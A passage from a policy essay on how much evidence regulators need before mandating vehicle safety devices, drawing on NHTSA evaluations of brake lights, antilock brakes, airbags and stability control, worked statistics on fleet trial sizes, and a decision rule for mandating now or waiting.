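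The condition was sensible because requiring a patented device could give one inventor a monopoly. But the law set no deadline for the certificate, and opponents could delay it by keeping a patent alive. The New York Times reported in 2012 that a gun rights group, the Calguns Foundation, had paid a fee to stop the inventor's patent from lapsing. The Department issued the certificate in May 2013.

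The law exempted models that California had already approved, so manufacturers kept selling those and stopped submitting new ones instead of building the pistols. They argued that the technology didn't work well enough for them to comply. The California Supreme Court held in 2018 that courts could not strike down the law merely because compliance was impossible. Federal vehicle standards are easier to challenge on this ground because they must be practicable. In March 2023 a federal judge blocked the requirement under the Second Amendment, noting that nobody in the country was selling a pistol that met it.

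A law's condition can be fully met without resolving the main doubt about a device. California's certificate, for example, settled a patent question but did not show that the codes would stay legible after thousands of shots or that any company would make the parts.

Later in 2023 the state passed a new law with a better condition. From 2028, it bars dealers from selling new semiautomatic pistols without microstamping, but only if the Department of Justice finds the technology viable. The Department had until March 2025 to investigate. If it finds the technology viable, it must also write performance standards, and it can license companies to make the parts, so the state no longer depends entirely on gun makers who would prefer the project to fail. The outcome depends heavily on what "viable" means. A code that transfers on most shots but not all could still be useful to detectives, who often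 find several cartridges at a scene.

### An evidentiary bar set by a president

In May 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on the scientific evidence that federal agencies use in their decisions. Under the order, this evidence should, among other things, be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies should generally publish the data and models behind important decisions. They should also avoid relying on highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they are relevant to the decision.

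The order does not require field evidence. A regulator with good track tests should be able to meet it, because others can repeat the tests. A regulator relying on forecasts of unfinished technology may have more trouble. When EPA predicted in 1980 that engineers would make a durable soot filter within five years, it relied on judgement about the pace of research, which nobody could reproduce in a laboratory.

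The order's demand for openness should apply equally when an agency wants to remove a requirement. In 2016, GAO asked the Department of Transportation to publish enough information for outsiders to replicate its analysis of train brakes. The Associated Press later found the missing $117 million by reviewing federal documents, which is a good reason to publish them.

As a test for new mandates, though, the order has the same weakness as the word "accurately" in the drunk-driving law, because it lists qualities that evidence should have without specifying how much is enough. Senior officials chosen by the administration handle alleged violations, and thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that this would let politics override research. The next president can also revoke the order with a signature, so a company deciding whether to spend ten years on a sensor can't plan around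 it.

### Why some tests stall

The default outcome when nobody produces the evidence determines who has a reason to produce it. Under section 7311, a railroad that disliked the electronic brakes could do nothing and wait for the repeal. A car maker that doesn't want to fit alcohol sensors is in a similar position today, although several car makers have put money into developing them.

Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole made the mandate the default when she revived the passive restraint rule in 1984. Manufacturers had to start fitting airbags or automatic belts in some cars from the 1987 model year and in all cars from the 1990 model year. She would drop the requirement only if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws meeting her criteria by April 1989. Car makers, who had long resisted passive restraints, now paid for a campaign to pass belt laws. Many states passed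 them, but several of the laws did not meet the criteria, and the requirement stayed.

Dole's condition was easy to check because anyone could read a state's law and look up its population. Nobody had to spend $100 million on tests or decide what "accurately" meant. Few questions about a new device are that simple, but legislators can write conditions that are easier to check than their usual ones. For example, Congress could have asked whether electronic brakes stopped a loaded train of a given length within a stated distance, and debated the value of avoided derailments separately.

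A mandate that takes effect unless somebody objects in time suits only some devices. The risk in Dole's default was mostly financial, because a failed airbag seldom makes a crash worse. The same default for the truck brakes of 1975 would have put dangerous vehicles on the road unless somebody proved the danger before the deadline. Alcohol sensors fall somewhere in between, because a faulty one can strand a sober driver. Where a faulty device can do serious harm, it is safer for the requirement to lapse unless good evidence supports it. The law should then give the job of testing, and the money for it, to somebody who wants the requirement to survive.

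## How well tests before a mandate have predicted results on the road

Tests before a mandate are useful only if they predict how a device will perform in ordinary traffic. People who want a device proven in use before it is mandated doubt that tests do this, while people who accept reasoned prediction think tests usually come close enough. NHTSA can partly answer the question from its evaluations. According to Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, the agency began measuring the effects of its standards in 1975, and some of the results have been disappointing.

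| Device | Expected effect | Evidence behind it | Measured effect | How NHTSA measured it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbags | About 9,000 fewer deaths a year from passive restraints | Crash tests and a fleet of 12,000 cars | About 2,800 lives saved in 2017 | Deaths in frontal crashes against deaths in other crashes |
| Centre brake light | 33% fewer rear impacts | Three fleet trials | 4.3% fewer | Police reports from eight states, 1989–95 |
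| Antilock brakes, cars | Fewer skids and shorter stops, with no official crash forecast | Track tests | 6% fewer crashes, almost no change in fatal ones | Same models with and without antilock, 1995–2007 |
| Antilock brakes, tractor-trailers | 8.86% fewer crashes | Engineers' review of 177 German crashes | 3% fewer | Police reports from seven states, older tractors against newer |
| Stability control | 36% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes in cars, 70% fewer in light trucks | Crash records of vehicles already on sale | 38% and 56% in a later update | Vehicles with and without the device |

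Five devices are too few to show how often tests mislead in general. A device that fails on the track may never reach the road, in which case nobody learns whether the test was wrong. Three of the five are brakes or brake lights, which depend on how drivers react, so the table probably overstates how much driver behaviour matters for technologies such as stronger car roofs. NHTSA also made most of these forecasts while arguing for a rule, which may have made them more optimistic.

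The measurements have limits too. Evaluators can't simply count crashes, because a car with a new device is usually newer and may have a different kind of owner. For the brake devices, they compared crashes that the device might affect with control crashes that it shouldn't:

change in risk = (affected ÷ control crashes, with the device) ÷ (affected ÷ control crashes, without it)

In an early study of antilock brakes, cars without them had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 control crashes, a ratio of 0.42. The same models with antilock brakes had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. The second ratio is about 28% higher, so the risk of a fatal run-off-road crash had apparently risen by that much. This comparison is valid only if nothing else that affects the ratio changed at the same time. Many models got airbags within a year of getting antilock brakes, for example, and if the analysis ignored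 this, lives saved by the airbags would be attributed to the brakes.

### The brake light that drivers got used to

The centre brake light, the extra red lamp at the height of a car's rear window, was a good candidate for a mandate because it was cheap and had more field evidence than most devices do. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) describes three trials from the late 1970s. Washington taxis with the lamp had 36% fewer rear impacts per million miles than similar taxis without it. The reduction was 35% among telephone company cars in four regions and 34% among New York taxis.

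NHTSA rounded these results down to 33% and required the lamp on new cars from September 1985. Its first evaluation found a 15% reduction in the summer of 1986, and its second found 11.3% in 1987. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) used insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 and found 5%. Kahane and Hertz followed the lamps through 1995 and estimated a long-term effect of 4.3%, about an eighth of the forecast.

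The most likely explanation is driver adaptation, in which people change their behaviour in response to a device. In the trials, almost no other car had a third brake light, so it stood out. Once most cars had one, drivers may have paid less attention to it. All three trials shared this novelty effect, so their close agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, and testing a fourth or fifth fleet would probably have given the same wrong result.

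Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap between the fleet trials and the later studies. The fleets' drivers reported their own crashes, whereas the later studies used police reports. The trials together also covered only about 100 struck cars with the lamp, although chance would be unlikely to produce three such similar results. Kahane and Hertz estimated a reduction of 5.1% for 1986, 8.5% for 1987 and 7.2% for 1988. The low figure for 1986 may be noise. They found no significant decline in the benefit from 1989 onwards, even though the share of cars with the lamp kept growing. This fits drivers getting used to the lamp within a few years better than a benefit that shrinks with every new lamp. Their 8.5% for 1987 is also lower than the 11.3% from NHTSA's earlier study of that year, so some of the apparent decline came from better methods.

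*The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (1999), a critical review, contrasts an expected 50% reduction in crashes with the 4% that the lamp achieved. This slightly overstates the gap, because the 50% referred only to crashes in which the car in front was braking. The 4% referred to all rear impacts, for which the trials had found a reduction of about 35%. The review also criticizes the research for lacking a valid theory of driver performance. Without an explanation of why the lamp worked, nobody could judge whether it would keep working once every car had one.

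The mandate was still worthwhile. Kahane and Hertz estimated that the lamps would cost about $206 million a year and prevent $655 million of property damage once every car and light truck had them. NHTSA had predicted savings of $434 million in 1983. If that was in 1982 dollars, like the cost estimate beside it, it equals about $666 million in the 1994 dollars that Kahane and Hertz used. The two savings figures are therefore very close, although the later one also includes light trucks and crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA's forecast of effectiveness was far too high, but it had allowed for this by using low estimates of the number of crashes and their cost, and by assuming no benefit on rural roads. A regulator with promising but thin evidence can similarly ask whether a rule's benefits would still exceed its costs if the device worked much less well than the trials suggest.

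### Antilock brakes that worked on the track

Antilock brakes for cars did very well in NHTSA's track tests. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, report that the agency tested 14 cars and light trucks with four-wheel antilock between 1988 and 1991. No vehicle turned sideways in 494 straight-line stops with the system on. With it off, vehicles turned in 72 of 88 stops on a road sealant that is very slippery when wet. Antilock shortened stops by 14% on wet pavement and 5% on dry concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

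In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring antilock brakes on cars. Many manufacturers were already selling cars with them, so evaluators could study real crashes before the agency decided. Their first results, in 1994, were puzzling. Fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads had fallen by 24%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains by 27%. But fatal run-off-road crashes had risen by 28%, which cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the same 28% increase. NHTSA shelved the requirement in July 1996.

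Researchers proposed several explanations. Drivers who felt the pedal vibrate might think something had broken and release it. Drivers might take corners faster because they trusted the brakes. Drivers who panic also often brake hard and wrench the wheel, and because antilock brakes keep the steering working, they could steer off the road and into a tree.

NHTSA spent several years testing these ideas with a driving simulator, interviews, crash investigations and recordings of everyday driving. It found that many owners didn't know how to use antilock brakes, but it saw little sign that drivers had become more aggressive. In one study, it measured the speeds of passing cars and found no significant difference between those with antilock brakes and those without, although the cars with them were slightly faster at each site. So driver adaptation is a less convincing explanation here than it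 is for the brake light.

From 1995, NHTSA and the industry ran a campaign telling owners of cars with antilock brakes to keep their foot firmly on the brake pedal. Studies around 2000 no longer found a significant increase in run-off-road deaths, and safety researchers mostly concluded that the earlier increase had come from drivers' inexperience with the brakes and had gone away. Harless and Hoffer, whose work Kahane and Dang summarize, found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking.

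But those studies used only two or three years of data, and an effect can stop being statistically significant just because the sample is small. With data from 1995 to 2007, Kahane and Dang found that antilock brakes still increased fatal run-off-road crashes of cars by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the brakes are most likely to activate. Antilock brakes also reduced fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals by 13%, and with other vehicles on slippery roads by 12%. Overall, fatal crashes fell by an estimated 1%, but the true effect could easily have been zero. Kahane and Dang still couldn't explain the increase in run-off-road crashes.

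The track tests correctly showed that antilock brakes stopped cars from skidding. But NHTSA's test drivers were experts who knew to brake firmly and steer gently, and the tests didn't include cars that were already sliding before the driver braked. A mandate based on those tests in 1992 would probably have relied on a forecast of lives saved that never came true, which makes this the best example for people who want proof from road use before a mandate. However, the brakes did reduce crashes of all kinds by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks, and injuries by about as much, so the example is less damaging to the other side than it may seem.

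### Why fleets say little about deaths

When NHTSA required antilock brakes on trucks in 1995, it knew a lot about their reliability from its trial of 200 tractors, but very little about how many crashes they would prevent. The American Trucking Associations argued that tractors with antilock brakes had crashed as often as the others, and NHTSA replied that the trial fleets' 14 crashes were too few to support any conclusion about safety.

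The agency was right, and no affordable trial would have been large enough. By the usual statistical rules, a study needs about 17,000 crashes among trucks with a device, and another 17,000 among similar trucks without it, to have a good chance of detecting a 3% reduction. Engineers instead reviewed reports of 177 heavy-vehicle crashes in Germany and judged which ones antilock brakes would have prevented. They concluded that combination vehicles, such as tractor-trailers, would have had 8.86% fewer crashes.

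Allen (2010), in *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, measured a 3% effect from antilock brakes. He compared tractors built before and after the mandate, using the same kind of ratio as the car studies. His first estimate was 7%, close to the forecast, but much of that came from the difference in age between the tractors, and the estimate shrank when he adjusted for it. The true effect may be somewhat higher than 3%, since some of the older tractors already had antilock brakes and some of the newer ones had antilock brakes that didn't work. A reviewer reading crash reports can easily overestimate a device's benefit by assuming that the driver would have used it well and that nothing else would have gone wrong.

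The forecast was less accurate for deaths. NHTSA expected antilock brakes on all heavy vehicles to prevent 320 to 506 deaths a year, or roughly 7% to 12% of the about 4,400 deaths it reported in crashes involving heavy vehicles in 1992. Allen found 2% fewer fatal crashes among tractor-trailers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The brakes greatly reduced jackknifing, as the engineers had expected, but in fatal crashes on fast roads, tractors with antilock ran into the back of other vehicles more often. William Trescott, who petitioned NHTSA to drop the antilock requirement, pointed to an 11% increase in fatal crashes on fast rural roads in Allen's data. NHTSA denied the petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011). Picking out one type of road exaggerates the harm, but the 11% figure shows that a 2% average reduction can include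 a much larger increase on some roads.

The trucking associations warned in 1995 that antilock brakes on cars weren't reducing crashes much. NHTSA answered that it was neither appropriate nor possible to apply car results to trucks, because trucks carry very different loads. In hindsight, the car data would have been a better guide than the German crash reports, because in both cars and trucks, antilock brakes modestly reduced crashes overall but hardly reduced fatal ones.

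The centre brake light had little or no effect on fatal crashes either. Fleet trials mostly count ordinary collisions, because fatal ones are too rare, and all three of these devices were less effective at preventing deaths than at preventing ordinary collisions. A regulator who applies a percentage from a fleet trial to the national death toll is therefore assuming that the device prevents both equally well, which was wrong in these cases.

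### People the airbag tests left out

The passive restraint rule was based on a forecast that it would prevent about 9,000 deaths a year, mostly through airbags. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017 and about 50,000 from 1987 to 2017. The U.S. Department of Transportation credits seat belts and airbags together with preventing 425,000 deaths, so belts account for most of that total.

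Part of the gap between the forecast and the results comes from higher seat belt use. The forecast assumed that one person in five would wear a lap belt, but by 2017 about nine in ten people in front seats wore a lap and shoulder belt. Belts save many of the people whom airbags would otherwise have saved.

Belt use can't explain the whole difference between the forecast and the results. NHTSA's evaluators estimate that an airbag reduces the risk of death by 14% for someone without a belt and by 11% for someone wearing one. At 14%, airbags would prevent 9,000 deaths a year only if about 64,000 people in front seats would otherwise die each year, which is more than have ever died on American roads in a year. Some of the cars in the forecast would have had automatic belts instead of airbags, but that explains only part of the difference. Crash tests probably made airbags look more effective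 than they are, because most of the tests involved fairly simple collisions. Many people who die in frontal crashes hit something at an angle, slide under a truck, or crash so violently that no restraint could save them.

The small airbag fleet of the 1970s had given a hint of this, since more people died in it than NHTSA's estimates implied.

The tests also missed the danger that airbags posed to children and short drivers. By 2008 NHTSA had attributed more than 290 deaths to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, most of them in cars built before the 1998 model year. Nearly all the passengers who died were children, including babies in rear-facing seats whose heads were inches from the airbag. Many of the drivers who died were short and sat close to the steering wheel. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but the early designs probably did more harm than good for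 children in the front seat.

The standard contributed to this. Cars had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so manufacturers used airbags powerful enough to stop him in time. The standard didn't require them to check what the same airbag did to a six-year-old leaning on the dashboard, or to use the gentler inflators that Wright had mentioned when he dismissed the risk to children. Most cars of the early 1990s didn't have those inflators.

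A larger trial fleet might not have revealed that airbags could kill. If airbags killed one person a year for every million cars that had them, roughly the rate in the mid-1990s, a fleet of 12,000 cars would have one such death about every 83 years. Coleman's planned fleet of 500,000 would have one every two years, and investigators might well have blamed it on the victim not wearing a seat belt.

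Laboratory tests could have found the danger from airbags much sooner if they had covered more kinds of people, and adding those tests would have cost less than any field trial. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a less severe test, and manufacturers quickly fitted less forceful airbags. In 2000 it issued a rule that added tests with dummies representing a baby, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman, and manufacturers phased in the new designs from the 2004 model year. Deaths from airbags in low-speed crashes became very rare, partly because of a campaign to put children in the back seat.

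### Faults that appear with mass production and age

Some faults develop only as a device ages, so tests of new devices miss them. The Japanese company Takata filled millions of its airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, which can degrade after years of heat and humidity. The inflator may then explode and spray metal at the car's occupants. These explosions have killed more than two dozen people in the United States, and manufacturers have recalled about 67 million of the inflators there. A new inflator could pass its tests, and most fleet trials would probably have missed the problem too, because they last only two or three years. Only accelerated ageing tests or long-term monitoring could have caught it in time.

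Poor maintenance causes a similar problem, as it did with truck antilock brakes. Forecasts usually assume that the device works, but Allen couldn't tell how many of the systems in his study were working when the trucks crashed.

Cost estimates based on prototypes can also be wrong. NHTSA studied prototypes of the centre brake light and predicted that it would add between $6.34 and $10.37 to the price of a car, in 1994 dollars. Engineers who took apart lamps from production cars put the figure at $13.60.

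### Stability control and evidence from cars already on sale

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to spin or slide wide, the system brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to bring it back on course. Mercedes-Benz first offered it in 1997, and by 2004 enough equipped vehicles were on the road for NHTSA to analyse their crashes.

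In its 2007 evaluation, NHTSA found that stability control reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and by 70% in light trucks, a category that includes sport utility vehicles and vans. It also found that the system reduced fatal crashes of all kinds by 14% in cars and 28% in light trucks, though only the reduction for light trucks was statistically significant. That same year, NHTSA issued a rule requiring stability control on all new cars and light trucks by September 2011. At the time, 22% of new cars and 53% of new light trucks already had it.

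The estimates have held up fairly well. A 2014 update, which the U.S. Department of Transportation summarizes, put the system's effectiveness at 37.8% for cars and 55.9% for light trucks. If these figures cover much the same crashes as the 2007 ones, the estimate for cars barely changed and the estimate for light trucks fell by a fifth. The early light-truck data came from a limited range of models, so it isn't surprising that the first estimate was somewhat too high.

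The effects of stability control were easier to predict than those of the other devices. It can act before the driver notices any danger, so it needs no skill and drivers have little chance to misuse it, whereas antilock brakes do nothing until the driver brakes. The evidence also came from production vehicles in everyday use by their owners, and there were more of these than any trial fleet could include.

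Early data from cars on sale were a good guide for stability control partly because it helps one car about as much whether or not other cars have it. The same is true of antilock brakes, and their early data were also a good guide. The first studies put the net effect on fatal crashes close to zero, and so did Kahane and Dang 15 years later. The brake light was different because its effect depended on other drivers finding it unusual, so neither taxi fleets nor early sales to ordinary buyers could show what would happen when every car had one.

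## What waiting costs, and whether field evidence can be had without a mandate

By the time NHTSA required stability control, enough people had bought it for the agency to count crashes. The airbag fleet of the 1970s had only 12,000 cars, which Wright thought were too few to overturn the forecast of lives saved. Simple arithmetic shows how many cars would have been enough and how long it would have taken to get an answer.

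### How many cars it takes to count deaths

In 1975, 25,929 people died in passenger cars in the United States (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Table 2-21*), and 106,705,934 passenger cars were registered (*Table 1-11*).

25,929 ÷ 106,705,934 = 2.43 deaths per 10,000 cars a year

Airbags protected people in the front seats in frontal crashes, but the federal total combines deaths in that group with all others. The steps below use an assumed rate of 1.4 such deaths per 10,000 cars a year, or about 58% of the total.

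Suppose that airbags prevent 30% of these deaths. A fleet that would have had E deaths without airbags then has 0.7E on average. The actual number varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the average, so the gap between E and 0.7E has to be large compared with that variation. If researchers accept a 5% risk of approving a useless airbag and want an 80% chance of recognizing a good one, they need:

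0.3 × E = 1.645 × √E + 0.84 × √(0.7 × E)

The solution is about 60 expected deaths. The time needed follows from the size of the fleet:

12,000 cars × 1.4 ÷ 10,000 = 1.68 deaths a year, and 60 ÷ 1.68 = 36 years

500,000 cars × 1.4 ÷ 10,000 = 70 deaths a year, and 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months

The cars in the smaller fleet would have been scrapped long before they provided enough data for an answer. The larger fleet, the size of Coleman's planned demonstration, would have provided enough quickly once all its cars were on the road. If dealers had sold them evenly over two years, expected deaths would have reached 60 about 22 months after the first sale.

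The assumed share of frontal deaths matters less than the size of the fleet. If that share is 40% instead of 58%, the small fleet needs 51 years and the large one 15 months. The size of the benefit matters much more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of deaths needed.

| True cut in frontal deaths | Expected deaths needed | 12,000 cars | 500,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60 | 36 years | 10 months |
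| 15% | 260 | 155 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 600 | 357 years | 8.6 years |

These figures also assume that researchers know how many people would have died in the same cars without airbags. If they have to estimate that from an equally small group of matching cars without airbags, the number of expected deaths needed in each group roughly doubles.

The same test would take longer today because driving is safer. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) puts deaths per mile 64% below the 1975 rate. If frontal deaths have fallen by the same proportion, a fleet would have to cover nearly three times as many miles, which would take 500,000 cars more than two years.

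Injuries are much easier to count than deaths. The small airbag fleet had 29 reported injuries, compared with the 60 that Adams estimated would have occurred without airbags. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference, so 12,000 cars were enough to show a benefit within three years if Adams's estimate was right. But if the true figure without airbags was 35, chance could easily explain the difference.

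Rare harms are harder to rule out. When a fleet has had no cases of some harm, statisticians put the highest plausible rate at about three divided by the cars' combined years of use. Even three years without an airbag death in Coleman's fleet would have ruled out only rates above two deaths a year per million cars, about twice the real rate.

### A rule for mandating now or waiting

Whether a wait is worthwhile depends on what people lose in the meantime. A simple version of the choice needs five more numbers:

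- p is the chance that the device works
- B is the number of lives it saves a year, if it works, once every vehicle has it
- W is how many years it takes to get the field evidence
- H is the number of people it kills a year, if it is dangerous, once every vehicle has it
- D is how many years the regulator takes to discover the danger and stop the mandate

If the evidence gives the right answer in the end, then mandating now is better when:

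p × B × W > (1 − p) × H × D

The left side is the expected loss from waiting. New devices spread slowly as people replace their vehicles, but starting W years late delays every stage of that process by W years, so the total loss is still B × W. The right side is the expected loss from a bad mandate. It is calculated as if the faulty vehicles stay on the road until they wear out, so a quick recall would reduce it.

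As an example based loosely on truck antilock brakes, suppose the brakes have a 50% chance of working. If they work, they save 400 lives a year, near the middle of NHTSA's 1995 forecast. If they are faulty, they kill 300 people a year, a made-up number because nobody measured it. A fleet study takes four years, and the regulator needs three years to stop the mandate, roughly how long the 1975 standard lasted.

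0.5 × 400 × 4 = 800 lives lost by waiting

0.5 × 300 × 3 = 450 lives lost by mandating now

So the regulator should mandate the brakes now. But the answer is easy to change.

| Values used | Lives lost by waiting | Lives lost by mandating now | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original values | 800 | 450 | Mandate |
| Brakes save 90 lives a year, not 400 | 180 | 450 | Wait |
| As above, but waiting takes 17 years | 765 | 450 | Mandate |
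| 90 lives, four-year wait, mistake stopped in one year | 180 | 150 | Mandate, narrowly |

Mandating now becomes worse than waiting if the standard saves fewer than 225 lives a year. NHTSA forecast at least 320, while Allen's later estimate of 2% fewer fatal crashes implies roughly 90. An error no bigger than the one NHTSA probably made is therefore enough to turn a good mandate into a bad one. But even at 90 lives a year, waiting is better only if it takes less than ten years, and NHTSA took almost 17 to replace the standard that Ely struck down.

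Leventhal made a similar comparison, without a formula, when he weighed the two possible mistakes in *International Harvester*. Ely's test for truck brakes depends only on the right side of the inequality.

The rule also doesn't account for cost. A device that turns out to be harmless but useless still costs money, and the Department of Transportation estimated the cost of airbags at $1.9 billion a year.

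Airbags could save so many lives that the case for mandating them without a field test hardly depends on the other numbers. If they had an 80% chance of working and would then save 9,000 lives a year, a five-year delay, the longest that critics of a field test expected, would lead to an expected 36,000 deaths. If a bad airbag would kill 1,000 people a year and NHTSA needed three years to stop it, the 20% chance of failure means that a mandate would lead to an expected 600 deaths. Even if working airbags saved only 2,800 lives a year, as they did in 2017, the expected deaths from waiting would be 11,200.

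Coleman could accept all this and still want to wait, because he worried that if drivers hated airbags, Congress might ban them, as it had banned the ignition interlock. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a history of NHTSA's rules, note that Congress banned interlocks even though safety advocates thought they might save 10,000 lives a year.

Suppose a ban would last ten years and a demonstration would remove the risk of a ban. If each year without airbags loses the same number of lives under either choice, the better choice is the one with fewer expected years without them. A five-year wait is therefore better than a mandate if the chance of a ban is above 50%. Neither Coleman nor Adams could have learned that chance from a crash test.

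### How long regulators have waited, and why

Mashaw and Harfst have argued since their 1990 book, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, that the courts drove NHTSA away from making rules. The agency lost six of the ten cases about its rules that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges asked for "real world" evidence that a device was feasible, but manufacturers could sue before anyone had to comply with a rule, so the rule had not yet produced any such evidence.

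NHTSA did much better when it ordered recalls. Courts let it establish a defect by showing that more than a few safety-related parts had failed, even if nobody had crashed. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and over 39 million from 1976 to 1980. Mashaw and Harfst report that lawyers and policy analysts inside the agency took control of rulemaking from the engineers, and that the head of the rulemaking office ended up at a remote research site in Ohio.

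Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee that the timing doesn't fit this explanation (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013). NHTSA lost three cases in 1972, including *Chrysler*, yet it issued an average of 56 final rules a year over the next four years, slightly more than before. Proposed rules fell sharply only after Congress banned the interlock in October 1974. Final rules then dropped to an average of 19 a year between 1977 and 1986.

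He also found that NHTSA completely won 61% of the 23 cases he could find up to 2013. When it lost, it could usually fix the rule and reissue it. He thought the decline more likely came from a smaller budget, weaker public support, and a new agency's need to write most of its basic rules in its first few years. The recall figures were also misleading, because they included recalls that manufacturers started themselves.

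Mashaw and Harfst replied that the number of rules is a poor measure of how much they achieve. In NHTSA's 2004 study, every standard with a measurable effect on deaths dated from 1974 or earlier, though the agency later strengthened some of them. Coglianese had pointed out that the yearly cost of safety standards rose from $268 a car in 1968–78 to $760 in 1991–2001. But by Mashaw and Harfst's figures, nearly all of the later increase came from airbags and side-impact protection, which NHTSA added to existing standards.

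The two court records are compatible. If NHTSA won four of its first ten cases and 14 of all 23, it won ten of the last 13. Mashaw and Harfst think it did better because it had stopped asking for much and mostly required things that manufacturers were already doing. That is plausible, but it would also be true if the agency had lost its ambition for some other reason.

Coglianese's argument about timing is stronger. Even if Mashaw and Harfst are right about the courts in general, demands for field evidence explain only part of the decline in new rules. NHTSA lost *Chrysler* because of the crash dummy, and reissued the rule with a better dummy about nine months later. Ely's decision did demand field evidence, but it came in 1978, after the number of new rules had fallen. Mashaw and Harfst have a better example in a 1972 tyre case, in which they say the court wanted real-world proof.

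Politics clearly caused some of the later delay. In the first 16 months of the Reagan administration, NHTSA withdrew or weakened rules, or dropped proposals, 21 times, and proposed to do so 19 more times. A new executive order required much more cost-benefit analysis while the agency was losing nearly a third of its professional staff. Its budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988. John Dingell, who had close ties to the car industry and chaired the House committee that oversaw NHTSA, blocked attempts to revive the agency's rulemaking.

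Demands for evidence can also be a cover for politics. An engineer told the political scientist Marissa Golden that Raymond Peck, then the head of NHTSA, kept sending back a proposal to require child-resistant hooks in back seats, at a dollar a car, to ask for a hook that cost 97 cents. Another employee told her that "everything was researched to death". Officials could stall a rule without rejecting it by asking for more research, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a delay is about evidence.

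The same problem affects the figures for overdue rules. Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). By 2022 it had issued six, all late. NHTSA (2024) gave a broader count.

| Law | Rulemakings ordered | Complete by December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 21 | 17 |
| 2015 | 25 | 17 |
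| 2021 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 57 | 38 |

These two counts cover different sets of rules, so they don't show that NHTSA sped up after 2022. But the agency said that extra money from the 2021 law had helped it finish 37 rules in three years, which suggests that resources matter. Its staff has since fallen from 790 in 2024 to a reported 554 in January 2026.

NHTSA told Congress that it sometimes needs complex technical research before it has enough data to meet the legal requirements for a rule. Agency officials and outside experts also blamed the administration's priorities for the missing rules, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Implementing Leading Practices Could Improve Management of Mandated Rulemakings and Reports* (2022). GAO recommended better project schedules, which suggests that a shortage of crash data was not the main problem. Nobody has worked out how many years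 of delay each cause added.

Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece in the trucking press, describes a fairly uncontroversial rule on tyre testing that Congress wanted by October 2015 and that still isn't finished. NHTSA's proposal for automatic emergency braking on trucks has also stalled, but in that case drivers had reported a specific danger. One said that a false activation on a snowy road in Michigan had made her truck jackknife.

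The article calls the second delay "a feature, not a bug". It may be right that the systems weren't ready, but waiting is useful only if someone is measuring how often they brake when they shouldn't, and NHTSA's investigation of false braking has been open for more than three years.

### Ways to get field data without a mandate

Manufacturers often sell a safety device before the law requires it. Mashaw and Harfst looked at 18 life-saving car technologies that NHTSA associated with its standards. Manufacturers had introduced all 18 voluntarily, and 14 were in at least half of new cars when the requirement for each took effect.

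This makes voluntary sales look more reliable than they are. Nine of those 14 came from NHTSA's first set of standards, which Congress had told it to base on existing ones. The list also leaves out any device that manufacturers didn't want to sell and regulators never managed to require. Mashaw and Harfst themselves think that letting the industry decide how quickly to introduce airbags may have led to avoidable deaths.

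Price affects how many cars get a safety technology without a mandate. By early 1979, about 65,000 American cars had automatic belts, over five times as many as had airbags, which cost more. Wright answered the objection that owners would disable passive restraints by pointing out that few owners of the cars with automatic belts had done so. Regulators can also encourage sales without a mandate. NHTSA's star ratings, for example, tell buyers how cars did in crash tests and which optional safety features they have.

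If too few people buy a device, the government can buy it instead. In the 1980s it ordered cars with airbags for its own fleet and paid to fit airbags to state police cars. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* concluded that these projects were too small to measure how many deaths and injuries airbags prevented, but would give useful information about production, reliability and whether drivers accepted airbags. That information would have helped with Coleman's worry and with the kind of fault that ruined truck antilock brakes.

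The government could have had the evidence if it had been willing to pay for a fleet big enough to measure deaths. Such a fleet need not cost much compared with a mandate. At the Department's estimate of $190 per car, airbags for 500,000 cars would have cost $95 million, an amount a full mandate would have cost in less than three weeks. The fleet's airbags would probably have cost more than that, because the estimate was for mass production.

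Choosing vehicles that people drive a lot also helps. General Motors put 1,000 airbag cars into high-mileage fleets, where they covered more than 19 million miles in about a year. Each car averaged roughly twice the mileage of a typical American car at the time, so evidence accumulated about twice as fast. Even so, only nine of their crashes were of the kind that should set off an airbag.

Another country's mandate can provide far more data than any trial. According to Mashaw and Harfst, NHTSA based many of its later rules on either industry practice or standards already in wide use abroad. Copying is easy, but another country has to mandate the technology first. The results also may not apply elsewhere. Airbags would have looked less valuable in Australian cities, where most people already wore seat belts, than in the United States.

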